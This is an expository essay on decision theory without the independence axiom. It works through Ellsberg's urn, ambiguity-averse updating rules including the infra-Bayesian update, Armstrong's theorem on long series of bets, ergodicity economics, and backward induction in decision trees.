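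A reader replied that Alice and Bob could first give up their power, then toss a coin they both trust and build an AI that pursues only the winner's goals. That AI would satisfy independence, but the pair would still have to prefer the toss to either result, so their agreement would violate independence instead. The agreement is also harder for them to make, because neither can hand over control of their future choices, and the loser has a reason to back out.

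### One agent or several

Alice and Bob each satisfy independence. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, whether or not California is possible. Only the couple reverses its preference, so the example may not concern the rationality of an agent at all. One critic said that after the offer falls through, Bob still wants to live in Boston, and the only drawback is that he would break a promise to Alice. The critic also thought the couple could do better with a contract under which they move to Boston and Bob compensates Alice. Garrabrant replied that he had chosen such a large decision because efficient compensation might be impossible. He also asked why someone would accept that Bob has preferences but deny that the couple does.

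He thinks that individuals should often treat their own conflicting desires in the same way. According to *unpacking geometric rationality*, he justifies Nash bargaining as what someone would choose if she didn't know which of the parties she was. The same essay raises a difficulty for anyone designing an agent, since the agent knows who it is. A person with mixed desires isn't unsure which desire she is, so this justification doesn't easily apply to her.

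The geometric average also needs a zero point for each party. Adding 0.5 to all of Bob's utilities doesn't change how he ranks lotteries. But Atlanta now scores √(0.6 × 0.7), or about 0.648, and Boston scores √(0.4 × 1.0), or about 0.632, so the couple would choose Atlanta even without California. In a negotiation, zero is naturally what a party gets if the talks fail. It also makes sense that a deal scores 0 if it gives one party 0, since that party would refuse it. Zero is harder to place for one of a person's desires, because there is usually no equivalent of the talks failing.

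A weighted sum has the opposite problem. Adding a constant to one party's utilities doesn't change the ranking of options, but multiplying them by a large number gives that party control of every decision. Under the geometric average, multiplying them doesn't change the ranking.

### Undoing the compromise

This all assumes that the agent keeps to the policy it chose. In the smallest example, if an agent that updates sees the coin select X, its score falls from 0.5 to 0. Like the parent, it will want to toss again, but it will accept far worse lotteries. It will prefer a 1 per cent chance of X, a 1 per cent chance of Y and a 98 per cent chance of something worthless under both functions to X for certain, because that lottery scores 0.01.

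Garrabrant's *respecting your local preferences* gives a less extreme case, in which a person may be in any of five worlds. In each she can divide her time between playing video games and pressing a button that might save the world. The button is twice as effective in world 2 as in world 1, three times as effective in world 3, and so on. The part of her that wants to save the world has weight 2/3, and the part that wants to play has weight 1/3. Saving the world is astronomically valuable, but under the geometric average that gives the part that wants to save it no extra influence.

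If we treat the five worlds as equally likely, the policy with the highest score is to press the button all the time in worlds 3, 4 and 5 and play all the time in worlds 1 and 2. If pressing the button all the time in world 1 achieves one unit, this policy achieves 3 + 4 + 5 = 12 units from button-pressing, plus two worlds' worth of games.

If she learns which world she is in, updates, and applies the same rule again, she will spend two-thirds of her time on the button and one-third on games, whichever world it is. Over the five worlds, the part that wants to save the world gets 2/3 × 15 = 10, and the part that wants to play gets 5/3. Each part gets a sixth less than it would have if she had kept to the policy.

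## An urn with unknown proportions

Garrabrant's agent has several utility functions but only one probability for each outcome. An agent can also have one utility function and several probability distributions, with no opinion about which is right. Daniel Ellsberg described the standard example in 1961. An urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are red and 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball at random, and a winning bet pays a prize with a utility of 1.

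| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 1 | 0 | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1 | 0 | 1 | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| Black or yellow | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |

Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Both times they take the bet whose chance of winning they know. No probabilities fit this pair of choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than black and the second implies the opposite.

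The choices also violate Savage's sure-thing principle. Both bets in a pair have the same prize on yellow, yet people switch from red to black when that prize rises from 0 to 1. Economists call this kind of uncertainty "ambiguity". Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) survey the many experiments that Ellsberg's urns inspired.

### Judging a bet by its worst case

In 1989 David Schmeidler and Itzhak Gilboa, who later modelled the forgetful driver as two agents, published a rule that fits these choices. Their agent has a set C of probability distributions and values a bet f at its lowest expected utility over that set:

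V(f) = min E_P[u(f)], where P ranges over C.

This is the maxmin rule. To apply it to the urn, let k be the proportion of black balls, which can be anything from 0 to 2/3, and let x be the prize on yellow. Betting on red has an expected utility of 1/3 + x(2/3 − k), and betting on black has k + x(2/3 − k). The agent takes the lowest value of each:

| Prize on yellow | Bet on red | Bet on black |
|---|---|---|
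| x = 0 | **1/3** | 0 |
| x = 1 | 1/3 | **2/3** |

When x is 1, the proportion of black balls doesn't affect the bet on black, because yellow balls take the place of any missing black ones and also win.

This agent satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom for lotteries with known probabilities, because its set then contains one distribution and the rule gives expected utility. The axiom fails when we extend it to bets with unknown odds. A bet on black alone is worth 0 to the agent, and so is a bet on yellow alone. But if the agent tosses a fair coin to decide which bet to make, it wins with probability ½k + ½(2/3 − k) = 1/3, whatever the urn contains. Like the parent with the car, it prefers a mixture of two options it values equally to either option alone.

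An updateless agent can use the maxmin rule. Each policy gives one lottery for each possible proportion of black balls, and the agent picks the policy whose worst lottery is best.

### When the ball isn't yellow

Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, study a version in which the agent learns, after the draw but before betting, whether the ball is yellow. The agent gets x if the ball is yellow and otherwise bets on red or black. The bet doesn't affect x, so there is no cross-branch effect, and the two plans have the values in the table above. The agent plans to bet on red if x is 0 and on black if x is 1.

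Suppose the ball isn't yellow, and the agent updates each of its distributions separately by Bayes's rule. The probability of red becomes

(1/3) / (1/3 + k),

which ranges from 1 if the urn has no black balls to 1/3 if it has no yellow ones. Betting on red is now worth 1/3. Betting on black is worth 0, because there may be no black balls. The prize on yellow has dropped out of the calculation, so the agent bets on red in both cases. When x is 1, it abandons a plan worth 2/3 for one worth 1/3.

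The problem arises because the agent looks for a new worst case after the draw. Before the draw, an urn without black balls did not count against the plan of betting on black, because it would produce a winning yellow ball two times in three. After the draw, the agent counts that urn against the bet on black but no longer counts the yellow balls in the bet's favour.

Other ways of updating have similar problems. Maximum likelihood updating keeps only the distributions that made the observation most probable. Here that leaves only the urn with 60 black balls and no yellow ones, so the agent bets on black in both cases and breaks its plan when x is 0. Any agent that ignores x at this point makes the same bet in both cases, so it must break one of its two plans.

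Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, describes this as a trade-off among separability, dynamic consistency and the freedom to have any attitude to ambiguity. An economist can have any two in full, or some of each.

### Restricting the set of distributions

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider kept separate updating but required the agent's set of distributions to meet a condition called rectangularity. *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) explains the condition and applies it to the urn. A set is rectangular if it contains every distribution that takes the probability of each possible observation from one member of the set and the probabilities given that observation from another. If the set is rectangular, separate updating never reverses a plan.

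The urn fails this test. If it has no black balls, the chance that the ball isn't yellow is 1/3. If it has no yellow balls, the chance of red given that the ball isn't yellow is also 1/3. Multiplying the two gives red a probability of 1/9, but the agent knows that a third of the balls are red.

The agent could add all the missing combinations to its set of probability distributions. The probability of red would then range from 1/9 to 1. With x at 1, betting on red would be worth 1/3 and betting on black would be worth nothing, so the agent would plan to bet on red and then do so. It would be consistent, but only because it had given up its knowledge that exactly a third of the balls are red.

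Alternatively, it could remove distributions and keep the probability of red at 1/3. Combining an urn that has a proportion k of black balls with one that has k′ gives red a probability of

1/3 × (1/3 + k) / (1/3 + k′),

which equals 1/3 only if k and k′ are the same. The agent would have to settle on a single distribution and maximise expected utility. Neither change leaves it with Ellsberg's choices.

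The original set is rectangular if the agent learns whether the ball is red, since it already knows the chance of red. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a theory of rational choice shouldn't apply only to convenient observations. Siniscalchi reports that considering only such observations has nevertheless been the most popular approach in applications. This is understandable, because economists can decide what the people in their models learn. But the approach doesn't tell an agent what to do after it learns that the ball isn't yellow.

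### Letting the update depend on the plan

Hanany and Klibanoff keep all the original distributions and the plans based on them. After the observation, the agent applies Bayes's rule only to distributions that leave its plan optimal. Hanany and Klibanoff allow the agent to randomise between its bets, so the plan must also be at least as good as choosing a bet by tossing a coin.

If x is 1, the agent keeps the urns with at least as many black balls as red ones. The probability of red is then between 1/3 and 1/2, so betting on black is worth 1/2 and betting on red is worth 1/3. If x is 0, the agent keeps the urns with no more black balls than red ones, and betting on red is worth more.

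One possible urn, with 30 balls of each colour, remains in both cases, so the agent could apparently update that one alone and ignore x. Hanany and Klibanoff rule this out by adding a third bet that pays the same amount, say 0.6, on red and on black. Before the draw, the new bet is worth 0.2 if x is 0 and 0.6 if x is 1, so the original plans are still best. After the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow, the new bet is worth 0.6 for certain. The agent must then give red a probability of at least 0.6 to keep betting on red when x is 0, but at most 0.4 to keep betting on black when x is 1, so no single distribution works in both cases.

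Hanany and Klibanoff (2008), in *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences*, extend the approach to other rules. In one example, with the colours changed to match those used here, the agent thinks that two urns are equally likely, one with 20 black balls and one with 40. It averages over the two but dislikes the spread between them. Bayes's rule gives the urn with 20 black balls a probability of about 0.42 after the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow. Their rule gives it about 0.46 if the agent planned to bet on red with x at 0, and about 0.38 if it planned to bet on black with x at 1.

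It is odd for an agent's opinion about what is in the urn to depend on a prize it can no longer win. Hanany and Klibanoff defend update rules that allow this, arguing that an agent would want such a rule if it had to adopt one in advance. The usual argument for UDT is similar.

### Carrying the excluded branch along

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed a different update as part of infra-Bayesianism, a theory that grew out of research on AI alignment. They started from the idea that an agent is part of a world more complicated than itself, so none of the hypotheses it can compute will describe that world exactly. The agent may still be able to learn some facts about the world, such as that a third of the balls are red, and apply the maxmin rule to everything consistent with them.

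*Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, signed by Diffractor and Vanessa, argues that a set of probability distributions doesn't contain enough information for consistent updating. The agent must also track the expected utility it would have received in the branches it has ruled out. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives a readable version of the update. Each distribution becomes a pair (m, c), where m assigns weights to outcomes and c is a constant. The value of a bet under a pair is its weighted sum of utilities plus c, and the agent judges the bet by its lowest value across all the pairs.

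At the start, the weights are ordinary probabilities and c is 0. When the agent observes something, it deletes the weights of the excluded outcomes and leaves the others unchanged. It then adds to c whatever the excluded outcomes contributed to expected utility.

The pair for a proportion k of black balls starts with weights of 1/3 on red, k on black and 2/3 − k on yellow. After the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow, the weights on red and black stay the same, and the constant is x(2/3 − k).

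| Prize on yellow | Constant | Bet on red | Lowest value | Bet on black | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0 | 1/3 | **1/3** | k | 0 |
| x = 1 | 2/3 − k | 1 − k | 1/3 | 2/3 | **2/3** |

These are the values the bets had before the draw, so the agent bets on red if x is 0 and on black if x is 1. It still follows the best policy after updating.

A final step rescales the values so that receiving 0 on every remaining ball is worth 0 and receiving 1 on every remaining ball is worth 1. When x is 1, the values already meet this condition. When x is 0, a sure win is worth only 1/3, because the urn may contain no black balls, so the agent multiplies every value by 3. Betting on red is then worth 1, the same as a sure win, although the ball may well be black. The two are equal because the worst urn for a sure win has no black balls, and in that urn a bet on red can't lose once yellow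 is excluded. The rescaling never changes which bet ranks higher.

Gilboa and Schmeidler had already described rules of this kind in 1993. The agent with squared weights in the Allais tree did something similar when it still counted the red card it hadn't drawn. Hanany and Klibanoff consider a related rule by Machina and Schmeidler and object that an agent's preferences after such an update may not belong to the family of preferences it started with. Kosoy and Appel avoid this problem by using a larger family, since updating a set of pairs gives another set of pairs.

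The agent still gives up separability, because the constant depends on the prize for yellow. It may also depend on what the agent itself would have done in the excluded branch. In an example from Kosoy and Appel, the agent sees a fair coin land and says "heads" or "tails". It faces one of two payment schemes and has no probability for either. One scheme pays 1 for naming the side that the coin shows. The other pays 1/2 on tails whatever the agent says, and on heads pays 1 for saying "tails" and nothing for saying "heads". The worst-case values of the four policies are:

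| What the agent says on tails | Says "heads" on heads | Says "tails" on heads |
|---|---|---|
| "Tails" | 0.25 | **0.5** |
| "Heads" | **0.25** | 0 |

If the coin lands heads, the agent should give the same answer it would have given on tails. No predictor is involved, and the agent's answer on one side of the coin doesn't affect the payment on the other. Without the constants, both answers on heads would have a worst case of 0, and the agent would be indifferent between them.

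### Omega and the worst case

Kosoy and Appel also wanted their theory to cover games like Omega's, where the policy does affect another branch. They use what they call the Nirvana trick. The agent considers a separate world for each policy that a predictor might expect. If the agent ever acts against the prediction in one of these worlds, it gets an infinite reward there.

In Nesov's game, Omega expects the agent to pay in one world and to refuse in the other. Paying earns an average of $4,950 in the first world and an infinite reward in the second, so its worst case is $4,950. Refusing earns an infinite reward in the first world and nothing in the second, so its worst case is nothing. Paying has the better worst case, so the agent pays. The infinite rewards ensure that the worst case is always a world in which Omega predicted correctly. This version of the trick works only for policies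 that don't randomise.

Aryal and colleagues built a small working agent on these principles. In a test with ambiguity, its worst-case regret (the most it could fall short of the best policy) was lower than that of standard learning agents. It also took only the closed box in Newcomb's problem, but this isn't evidence for the maxmin rule, because an updateless agent that maximises expected utility does the same.

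Much of the other recent work is about learning. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), Kosoy uses an Ellsberg-style urn to motivate the maxmin rule for an agent that chooses repeatedly among uncertain options. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) proves limits on the regret of agents with ambiguous beliefs, and *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) studies the computation such agents need. These results help to show what an agent can achieve if it judges by the worst case. They don't settle whether it should judge that way, which economists had already disagreed about.

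### Sunk costs and unwanted information

Al-Najjar and Weinstein think that Ellsberg's choices are mistakes, and that this becomes clear once people make them in stages. They count choices as rational if the person would still stand by them after seeing them analyzed, a test they take from Gilboa and Schmeidler. They published a revised version of their paper as *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009).

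One of their examples concerns a sunk cost. Suppose that before the draw the agent can pay 0.3 to raise the prize on yellow from 0 to 1. Paying and then betting on black is worth 2/3 − 0.3, or about 0.37, while not paying and betting on red is worth about 0.33. So a consistent agent pays, and bets on black if the ball isn't yellow. If the price had been 0.4, it would have kept its money and bet on red. Once yellow is ruled out, the bets in the two cases differ only by a sunk cost, which economics students learn to ignore.

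Siniscalchi replies that the sunk cost is a distraction. If the higher prize were free, an agent that had it would still bet on black and an agent that lacked it would still bet on red. The price only determines which of the two situations the agent ends up in. This is right, but the underlying complaint is that the agent's bet depends on a prize it can no longer win, and anyone who gives up separability has to accept that dependence.

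An agent that keeps separability has other problems. If it is naive, it may pay a small fee for the chance to bet on black with x at 1, then switch to red when it learns that the ball isn't yellow. It ends up paying the fee for a bet on "red or yellow" that it could have had for free. Siniscalchi agrees that this is irrational.

A sophisticated agent foresees the switch. When x is 1, it ends up with a plan worth 1/3 if it is told whether the ball is yellow and 2/3 if it isn't, so it would pay up to 1/3 to stay ignorant. Al-Najjar and Weinstein find this especially strange in a theory meant for people who lack information. They accept that a smoker may throw away her cigarettes, because she can't reason her craving away. But an agent handles ambiguity with a model it made itself, they argue, and it could change that model.

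Siniscalchi agrees that someone who disliked her model's recommendations would have changed the model. But if she has thought about her preferences and still has them, he argues, a critic who calls them embarrassing is only reporting his own taste. Siniscalchi also denies that she dislikes information. By staying ignorant, she makes sure she will bet as she now prefers, so her choice reflects the value of commitment as well as the value of information.

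He separates the two with another example. Without information, the agent can bet only on "red or yellow", worth 1/3, or on black alone, worth nothing. With information, it learns whether the ball is yellow. If it is, the agent can collect a prize of 1, and if not, it chooses between red and black. If it could commit in advance, it would plan to bet on black and collect the prize on yellow, which is worth 2/3. Since it can't, it will bet on red and get 1/3. The information would be worth 1/3 if the agent could commit, and its inability to do so cancels that gain exactly.

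As with known probabilities, an updateless agent has no reason to avoid free information in these games, and neither does one that uses the infra-Bayesian update. The complaint about sunk costs still applies to both agents.

Siniscalchi prefers to keep separability, and he objects to Hanany and Klibanoff's rule. Suppose that the urn contains 30 red balls and at most 30 black ones. If x is 1 and the agent plans to bet on black, it can keep only the distribution with 30 balls of each colour, so the ambiguity disappears once it learns that the ball isn't yellow. If x is 0, it keeps every distribution and the ambiguity remains. But Ellsberg thought ambiguity depended on how much someone knows, and the agent has learned the same thing in both cases.

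This objection applies less to the infra-Bayesian update, which keeps every proportion of black balls whatever x is. The weights on red and black are the same in both cases, and only the constant differs. Al-Najjar and Weinstein could still object to calling these pairs beliefs, because they think beliefs should change only in response to facts, and the constant also contains payoffs.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that Ellsberg's choices reflect a habit from ordinary life, where someone who offers a bet often knows more than the person who takes it, or can influence the odds. Caution is sensible there, and people may carry it into experiments where nobody can tamper with the urn. Siniscalchi doubts that so many subjects in so many countries make the same mistake, and points out that some experiments try to control for it. In their *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein credit the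 early work on ambiguity with exposing a real gap in Bayesian methods, which don't explain what makes a belief reasonable.

Suppose two plans differ only if some event occurs. Dynamic consistency requires that an agent prefers one plan beforehand if and only if it prefers that plan after learning that the event has occurred. Galanis (2021), in *Dynamic consistency, valuable information and subjective beliefs*, proves that one direction of this requirement, from later preferences to earlier ones, is equivalent to never preferring less information to more. The agent that updates each distribution separately violates this direction when x is 1, because it prefers red after the observation and black before.

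Galanis also defines a weaker condition, which some ambiguity-averse agents can meet. Information is weakly valuable if the agent would accept some chance of getting it over certainly not getting it. The agent that updates separately fails this condition when x is 1. If it gets the information with probability a, its prospects are worth 2/3 − a/3, so even a small chance of learning whether the ball is yellow makes it worse off by its own earlier ranking. With the infra-Bayesian update, the agent bets on black whether or not it learns this, so its prospects stay at 2/3.

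## Many bets judged as one plan

An agent that breaks the independence axiom may refuse a bet offered on its own but accept the same bet as part of a set of a hundred. Suppose an agent scores a lottery by its mean minus half its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the results spread around the mean. Someone offers it independent bets, each with a mean of $1 and a standard deviation of $10. One bet scores 1 − 5 = −4 and refusing scores 0, so the agent refuses a single bet.

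If the agent takes n bets together, the total has a mean of n. Its standard deviation grows more slowly, as 10√n, because wins on some bets offset losses on others. The series therefore scores n − 5√n.

| Bets taken | Mean | Standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | −4 |
| 25 | 25 | 50 | 0 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | **50** |

Above 25 bets, the agent prefers the whole series to nothing.

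This change of sign doesn't violate independence. The axiom concerns mixtures, in which the agent gets either A or C, whereas an agent that takes two bets gets the results of both. An agent that maximises expected utility can change its mind in the same way. A commenter on *On The Independence Axiom* described an agent whose utility rises linearly with money but jumps at $1,000. It refuses an even chance of winning $999 or losing $1,000. But it accepts if it can also bet $10 on a coin the next day and the jump is large enough, because the two bets together could bring it to $1,000.

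The rule violates independence, as a free lottery ticket shows. The agent prefers $100 to nothing. A ticket with a 10 per cent chance of $100 has a mean of $10 and a standard deviation of $30, so it scores −5, and the agent would rather have nothing. Mixing each option with the same 90 per cent chance of $0 has reversed its preference. The agent would even pay $4 to avoid a ticket that can't lose it any money. The agent with the squared weights never makes that mistake, so this rule is useful mainly because its arithmetic is simple.

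### Who takes the hundred bets

Suppose the 100 bets come one at a time, and the agent sees each result before the next offer. To keep things simple, consider only plans that fix the number of bets in advance. The three kinds of chooser then behave very differently:

| Chooser | Bets taken | Score before the first bet |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 75 | 31.7 |
| Sophisticated | 0 | 0 |
| Resolute | 100 | **50** |

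The naive chooser keeps betting while more than 25 bets remain, because finishing the series still looks worthwhile. With 25 left, finishing scores 0, and we can suppose it stops. The sophisticated chooser knows it will refuse the last bet, which scores −4 on its own. That makes the 99th bet effectively the last, so it would refuse that one too, and by the same reasoning every earlier bet. An updateless agent takes all 100, like the resolute chooser.

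Bets that have already been settled also affect the agent's choice. If the updateless agent ranks policies from its standpoint before six such bets, taking a seventh raises its score from −6.25 to −6.23, so it accepts a bet it would have refused as its first.

### Armstrong's result

In *Expected utility without the independence axiom* (2009), Stuart Armstrong proved that a wide class of agents must accept most of the bets in a long enough series. He assumed that the agent has a utility function, so that one can speak of the mean and standard deviation of a lottery's utility. He then replaced independence with two conditions:

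- A lottery with a small enough spread is almost as good as its mean for certain. For every ε above 0 there is a δ above 0 such that the agent prefers any lottery with a positive mean μ and a standard deviation below δμ to a certain (1 − ε)μ.
- The agent is not risk-loving. It never prefers a lottery with a positive mean to getting that mean for certain.

Suppose this agent faces n independent lotteries with the same positive mean β and standard deviations below some fixed K. The total has a mean of nβ and a standard deviation below K√n. As n grows, the standard deviation becomes small relative to the mean, so the agent prefers the whole series to a guaranteed (1 − ε)nβ. If it refused more than a fraction ε of the lotteries, the rest would have a total mean below (1 − ε)nβ, and an agent that isn't risk-loving would find them worse than that guaranteed amount. It must therefore accept at least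 a fraction 1 − ε of the lotteries. Armstrong extends the proof to lotteries with different means that all exceed β. The agent must then accept lotteries that make up nearly all of the total mean.

The rule in the example meets both conditions, with δ equal to 2ε. Armstrong's proof guarantees that the agent accepts at least 90 per cent of the bets when there are more than 2,500. This agent accepts all of them when there are at least 26.

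Von Neumann and Morgenstern derive the utility function from preferences that satisfy independence, but Armstrong has to assume one at the start, which he revised the post to stress after two readers raised it. He also assumes that the agent judges the series as a whole. The sophisticated chooser in the table has preferences that meet both of his conditions, yet it would refuse every bet in a series of any length. The theorem therefore describes agents that can adopt a plan and keep to it, including updateless ones.

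The bets must also be independent. If all 100 depended on a single coin, the standard deviation of the total would be $1,000 and the series would score −400. Even a correlation as low as 0.04 between every pair of bets is enough to make the agent refuse the series, however long it is.

An updateless agent's bets may be connected in this way without the agent noticing. Suppose it has only a 10 per cent chance of being offered the 100 bets. Judged beforehand, a policy of accepting them has a mean of $10 and a standard deviation of about $43.60, which gives a score of about −11.8. The agent therefore refuses the bets if they are offered, although they would score 50 if it judged them at that point. A longer series wouldn't help, because all the bets depend on whether the offer comes. Whenever the chance of the offer is below one in five, a policy of accepting any fixed number of bets scores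 less than 0. The agent prefers the series to no bets, but prefers no bets to a 10 per cent chance of the series, so it still violates independence when it judges many bets together.

Some decisions are also too rare or too large to average out. In a follow-up post, *In conclusion* (2009), Armstrong gives the example of Pascal's mugging, where a stranger offers a tiny chance of something enormously valuable. If this happens only once, he argues, expected utility is "just another choice, rather than a logical necessity". For such cases he favours a rule that penalises huge standard deviations and approaches expected utility as the cases become more common. He thought a research institute he supported could do disproportionately more good with more money, so expected utility might favour spending its whole income on lottery tickets, but he would have been disappointed if it had done so.

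Readers of Armstrong's first post argued about whether it excused Allais's preferences. One said that people with those preferences would start maximising expected utility if they had many tickets in play, so nobody could exploit them. Another answered that a trader can swap the same few tickets back and forth with them without ever drawing one. With no draws, nothing averages out, so Armstrong's theorem does not protect them from the trader.

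### Betting for growth

Kendiukhov objects in *On The Independence Axiom* that Armstrong adds up the results of separate bets, whereas an investor's gains and losses compound. Consider a fair coin that adds 50 per cent to the stake on heads and takes away 40 per cent on tails. Someone who stakes all her wealth each round multiplies it by 1.05 on average. But a win and a loss together multiply it by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so her wealth typically changes by a factor of √0.9, or about 0.949, per round. A quarter stake does much better in a typical run:

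| Share staked | Average factor per round | Typical factor per round | Average after 100 rounds, from $100 | Median after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | **1.05** | 0.949 | **$13,150** | $0.52 |
| A quarter | 1.0125 | **1.006** | $346 | **$186** |

Staking everything has the higher average because of a few extremely lucky runs. Its standard deviation after 100 rounds is about 4,600 times its mean, so Armstrong's theorem, which requires a small standard deviation relative to the mean, doesn't apply to these dollar amounts.

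Kendiukhov draws on ergodicity economics, a programme developed by Ole Peters and collaborators, in which an agent maximises the growth rate of its wealth over time. He argues that such an agent is a resolute chooser that violates independence without becoming exploitable.

The coin doesn't show a violation. Take an agent that maximises the expected logarithm of its final wealth and stakes a fraction f each round. Each round adds, on average,

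½ log(1 + 0.5f) + ½ log(1 − 0.4f)

to the logarithm of its wealth. This is highest when f is 1/4, so the agent makes the same choice as the growth maximiser. It ranks lotteries by expected utility, so it satisfies independence. Its best stake is also a quarter whatever has happened so far, so it can follow the plan without giving up separability. As a commenter on the essay pointed out, Kendiukhov would need a case where the growth maximiser keeps to a plan that it would drop if it judged the remaining options alone.

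Armstrong's theorem also applies to the coin if the utility function is log wealth. The change in utility from each round at a quarter stake then has a positive mean and a bounded standard deviation, and these changes add across rounds. Kendiukhov's objection is therefore to using money as the utility function, and Armstrong left the choice of utility function open.

A high growth rate doesn't suit everyone either. One reader imagined playing ten rounds with $100,000 while holding far more in assets that can't be staked. Ten straight wins would turn the $100,000 into about $5.8 million. The reader saw little reason to aim for the best median result if that sum was small compared with their other assets. An agent with logarithmic utility for its total wealth would agree and stake almost all the money it could.

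### Other kinds of wealth

Kendiukhov replied that people often confuse ergodicity economics with logarithmic utility, and that the two agree only when wealth compounds. If the bets pay fixed sums, an agent following ergodicity economics maximises expected money, while an agent with logarithmic utility remains cautious. A different kind of change in wealth would require another function. The choice between A and B could then depend on C, because an agent following the theory would apply logarithms to the whole lottery if C compounded but not if C paid a fixed sum.

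The reader who had raised the objection answered that logarithmic utility is nearly linear for sums small compared with the agent's wealth, so the two agents would treat small bets alike. For large bets, the cautious agent seems to protect its growth better. With $100, it refuses a fair coin flip that wins $50 or loses $40. The agent that maximises expected money accepts, even though three losses in a row would cost more than the $100 it has.

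That bet shows a deeper problem with the reply. For an agent with $100, a toss that pays $50 or costs $40 gives an even chance of ending with $150 or $60, and so does one round of the compounding coin with everything staked. If the agent treats the bet as compounding, it values the bet at √(150 × 60), or about $94.87, and refuses. If it treats the payments as fixed sums, it values the bet at $105 and accepts. If only final wealth matters, the two bets are the same lottery, so the agent has no single ranking of lotteries to test against the independence axiom.

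The agent may have a good reason to distinguish the two if different bets will follow. But then the complete outcomes include the results of those later bets, and one fixed utility function can recommend different stakes in the two cases. Kendiukhov answers that the agent's preferences concern both final wealth and the process that produced it. He considers it trivial to rescue independence by adding the process to the outcome. That may be so, but it raises the same dispute about redescription as the parent's coin toss, and the axiom hasn't failed for lotteries over complete outcomes.

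Another reader thought the theory violates completeness instead, because no single function suits both a compounding lottery and a fixed-sum one. Kendiukhov replied that each gets its own function. This gives one growth rate in per cent and another in dollars, so the agent still needs a way to compare them. A third reader asked what the agent should do before it knows whether later bets will compound. Any mixture of a compounding lottery with a fixed-sum one raises the same question, so we can't check the violation Kendiukhov describes without answering it.

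*On The Independence Axiom* also uses growth to defend Ellsberg's choices. If someone stakes a fraction f of her wealth at even odds and wins with probability p, her growth rate is

p log(1 + f) + (1 − p) log(1 − f).

For a given stake, the growth rate is linear in p, so uncertainty about the urn does not lower average growth, as Kendiukhov claims it does when he calls the formula concave in p. If she stakes a fifth of her wealth, an urn where p is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8 gives an average growth rate of about 0.020, exactly the same as an urn where p is known to be 0.6. Kendiukhov also says, correctly, that knowing p would let her choose a better stake, but this gives her a reason to want information about the unknown urn, not a reason to prefer the urn where p is known to be 0.6.

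### What planning branch by branch saves

Someone who bets on the coin for ten rounds can reach 1,023 decision points. With three possible stakes at each, the number of policies is 3¹⁰²³, which has 489 digits. The agent with logarithmic utility doesn't need to compare the policies, because it can solve each round separately.

The saving is easier to see in a single-stage problem with ten possible observations and three actions after each, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 policies. If no action affects another branch, an agent that maximises expected utility needs only 30 values, one for each action after each observation, to pick the best action in every branch. With 20 observations there are about 3.5 billion policies, but the agent needs only 60 values. Without independence, the best action in one branch may depend on the actions in all the others, so in general the agent has to compare whole policies.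 An agent that satisfies independence can also have to do this when actions in one branch affect another, as in Omega's games.

Huntley (2011), in *Sequential Decision Making For Choice Functions On Gambles*, uses the term "normal form solution" for the method of listing every strategy and choosing once. Another method is to work backwards through the decision tree, replacing each part with its value. LaValle and Wapman (1986), in *Rolling Back Decision Trees Requires the Independence Axiom!*, argued that this works only for agents that satisfy independence. A reply, *Does Rolling Back Decision Trees Really Require the Independence Axiom?* (1987), defended working backwards without the axiom and held that the mistake is converting the tree into a list of strategies. An updateless agent can't accept this defence, because it starts by converting the tree in this way.

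Sarin and Wakker (1994), in *Folding Back in Decision Tree Analysis*, showed what else an agent loses if it works backwards without independence. Suppose two fair coins, one red and one blue, determine a prize:

| | Blue heads | Blue tails |
|---|---|---|
| Red heads | $100 | $60 |
| Red tails | $0 | $40 |

For an even chance of two prizes, the mean minus half the standard deviation equals three-quarters of the worse prize plus a quarter of the better one. The squared weights give the same value. If the red coin is tossed first, the agent values red heads at $70 and red tails at $10, so the whole gamble is worth $25. If the blue coin is tossed first, the agent values its two sides at $25 and $45, so the gamble is worth $30. An agent offered $28 for the gamble would sell it if the red coin comes first and keep it if the blue coin does, even though the order of the tosses doesn't affect the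 prizes.

Sarin and Wakker prove, without assuming known probabilities, that an agent that works backwards and ignores the order of such events must satisfy independence, given only mild assumptions such as preferring more money to less. Working backwards with the events in one order makes each row of the table separable from the other, and working backwards with them in the other order does the same for the columns. A theorem that W. M. Gorman published in 1968 then implies that every cell is separable. Sarin and Wakker note that Machina and McClennen can keep the order irrelevant by giving up separability, but that this rules out working backwards in the usual way.

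*Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) shows that a weaker condition than full independence can be enough to guarantee an optimal policy for agents that learn from comparisons between outcomes instead of numerical rewards. A policy counts as optimal here only if it is best at every point the agent can reach, judged by what can follow from there. A complete and transitive ranking doesn't guarantee that such a policy exists. In the paper's counterexample, the agent acts twice and sees a random signal in between. It prefers to press a certain button if one particular first action and signal are certain to have occurred, and prefers not to press it otherwise. At the start the signal is still random, so the agent wants never to press the button, but after that action and signal it wants to press it. An updateless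 agent ranks policies only from the start, so it still has a best policy in this example, which is never to press the button.

Colaço Carr and colleagues then add one direction of independence. If A is at least as good as B, then a mixture of A and C must be at least as good as the same mixture of B and C. They prove that any complete and transitive ranking that meets this condition has an optimal policy that needs no randomness and that the agent can find by working backwards.

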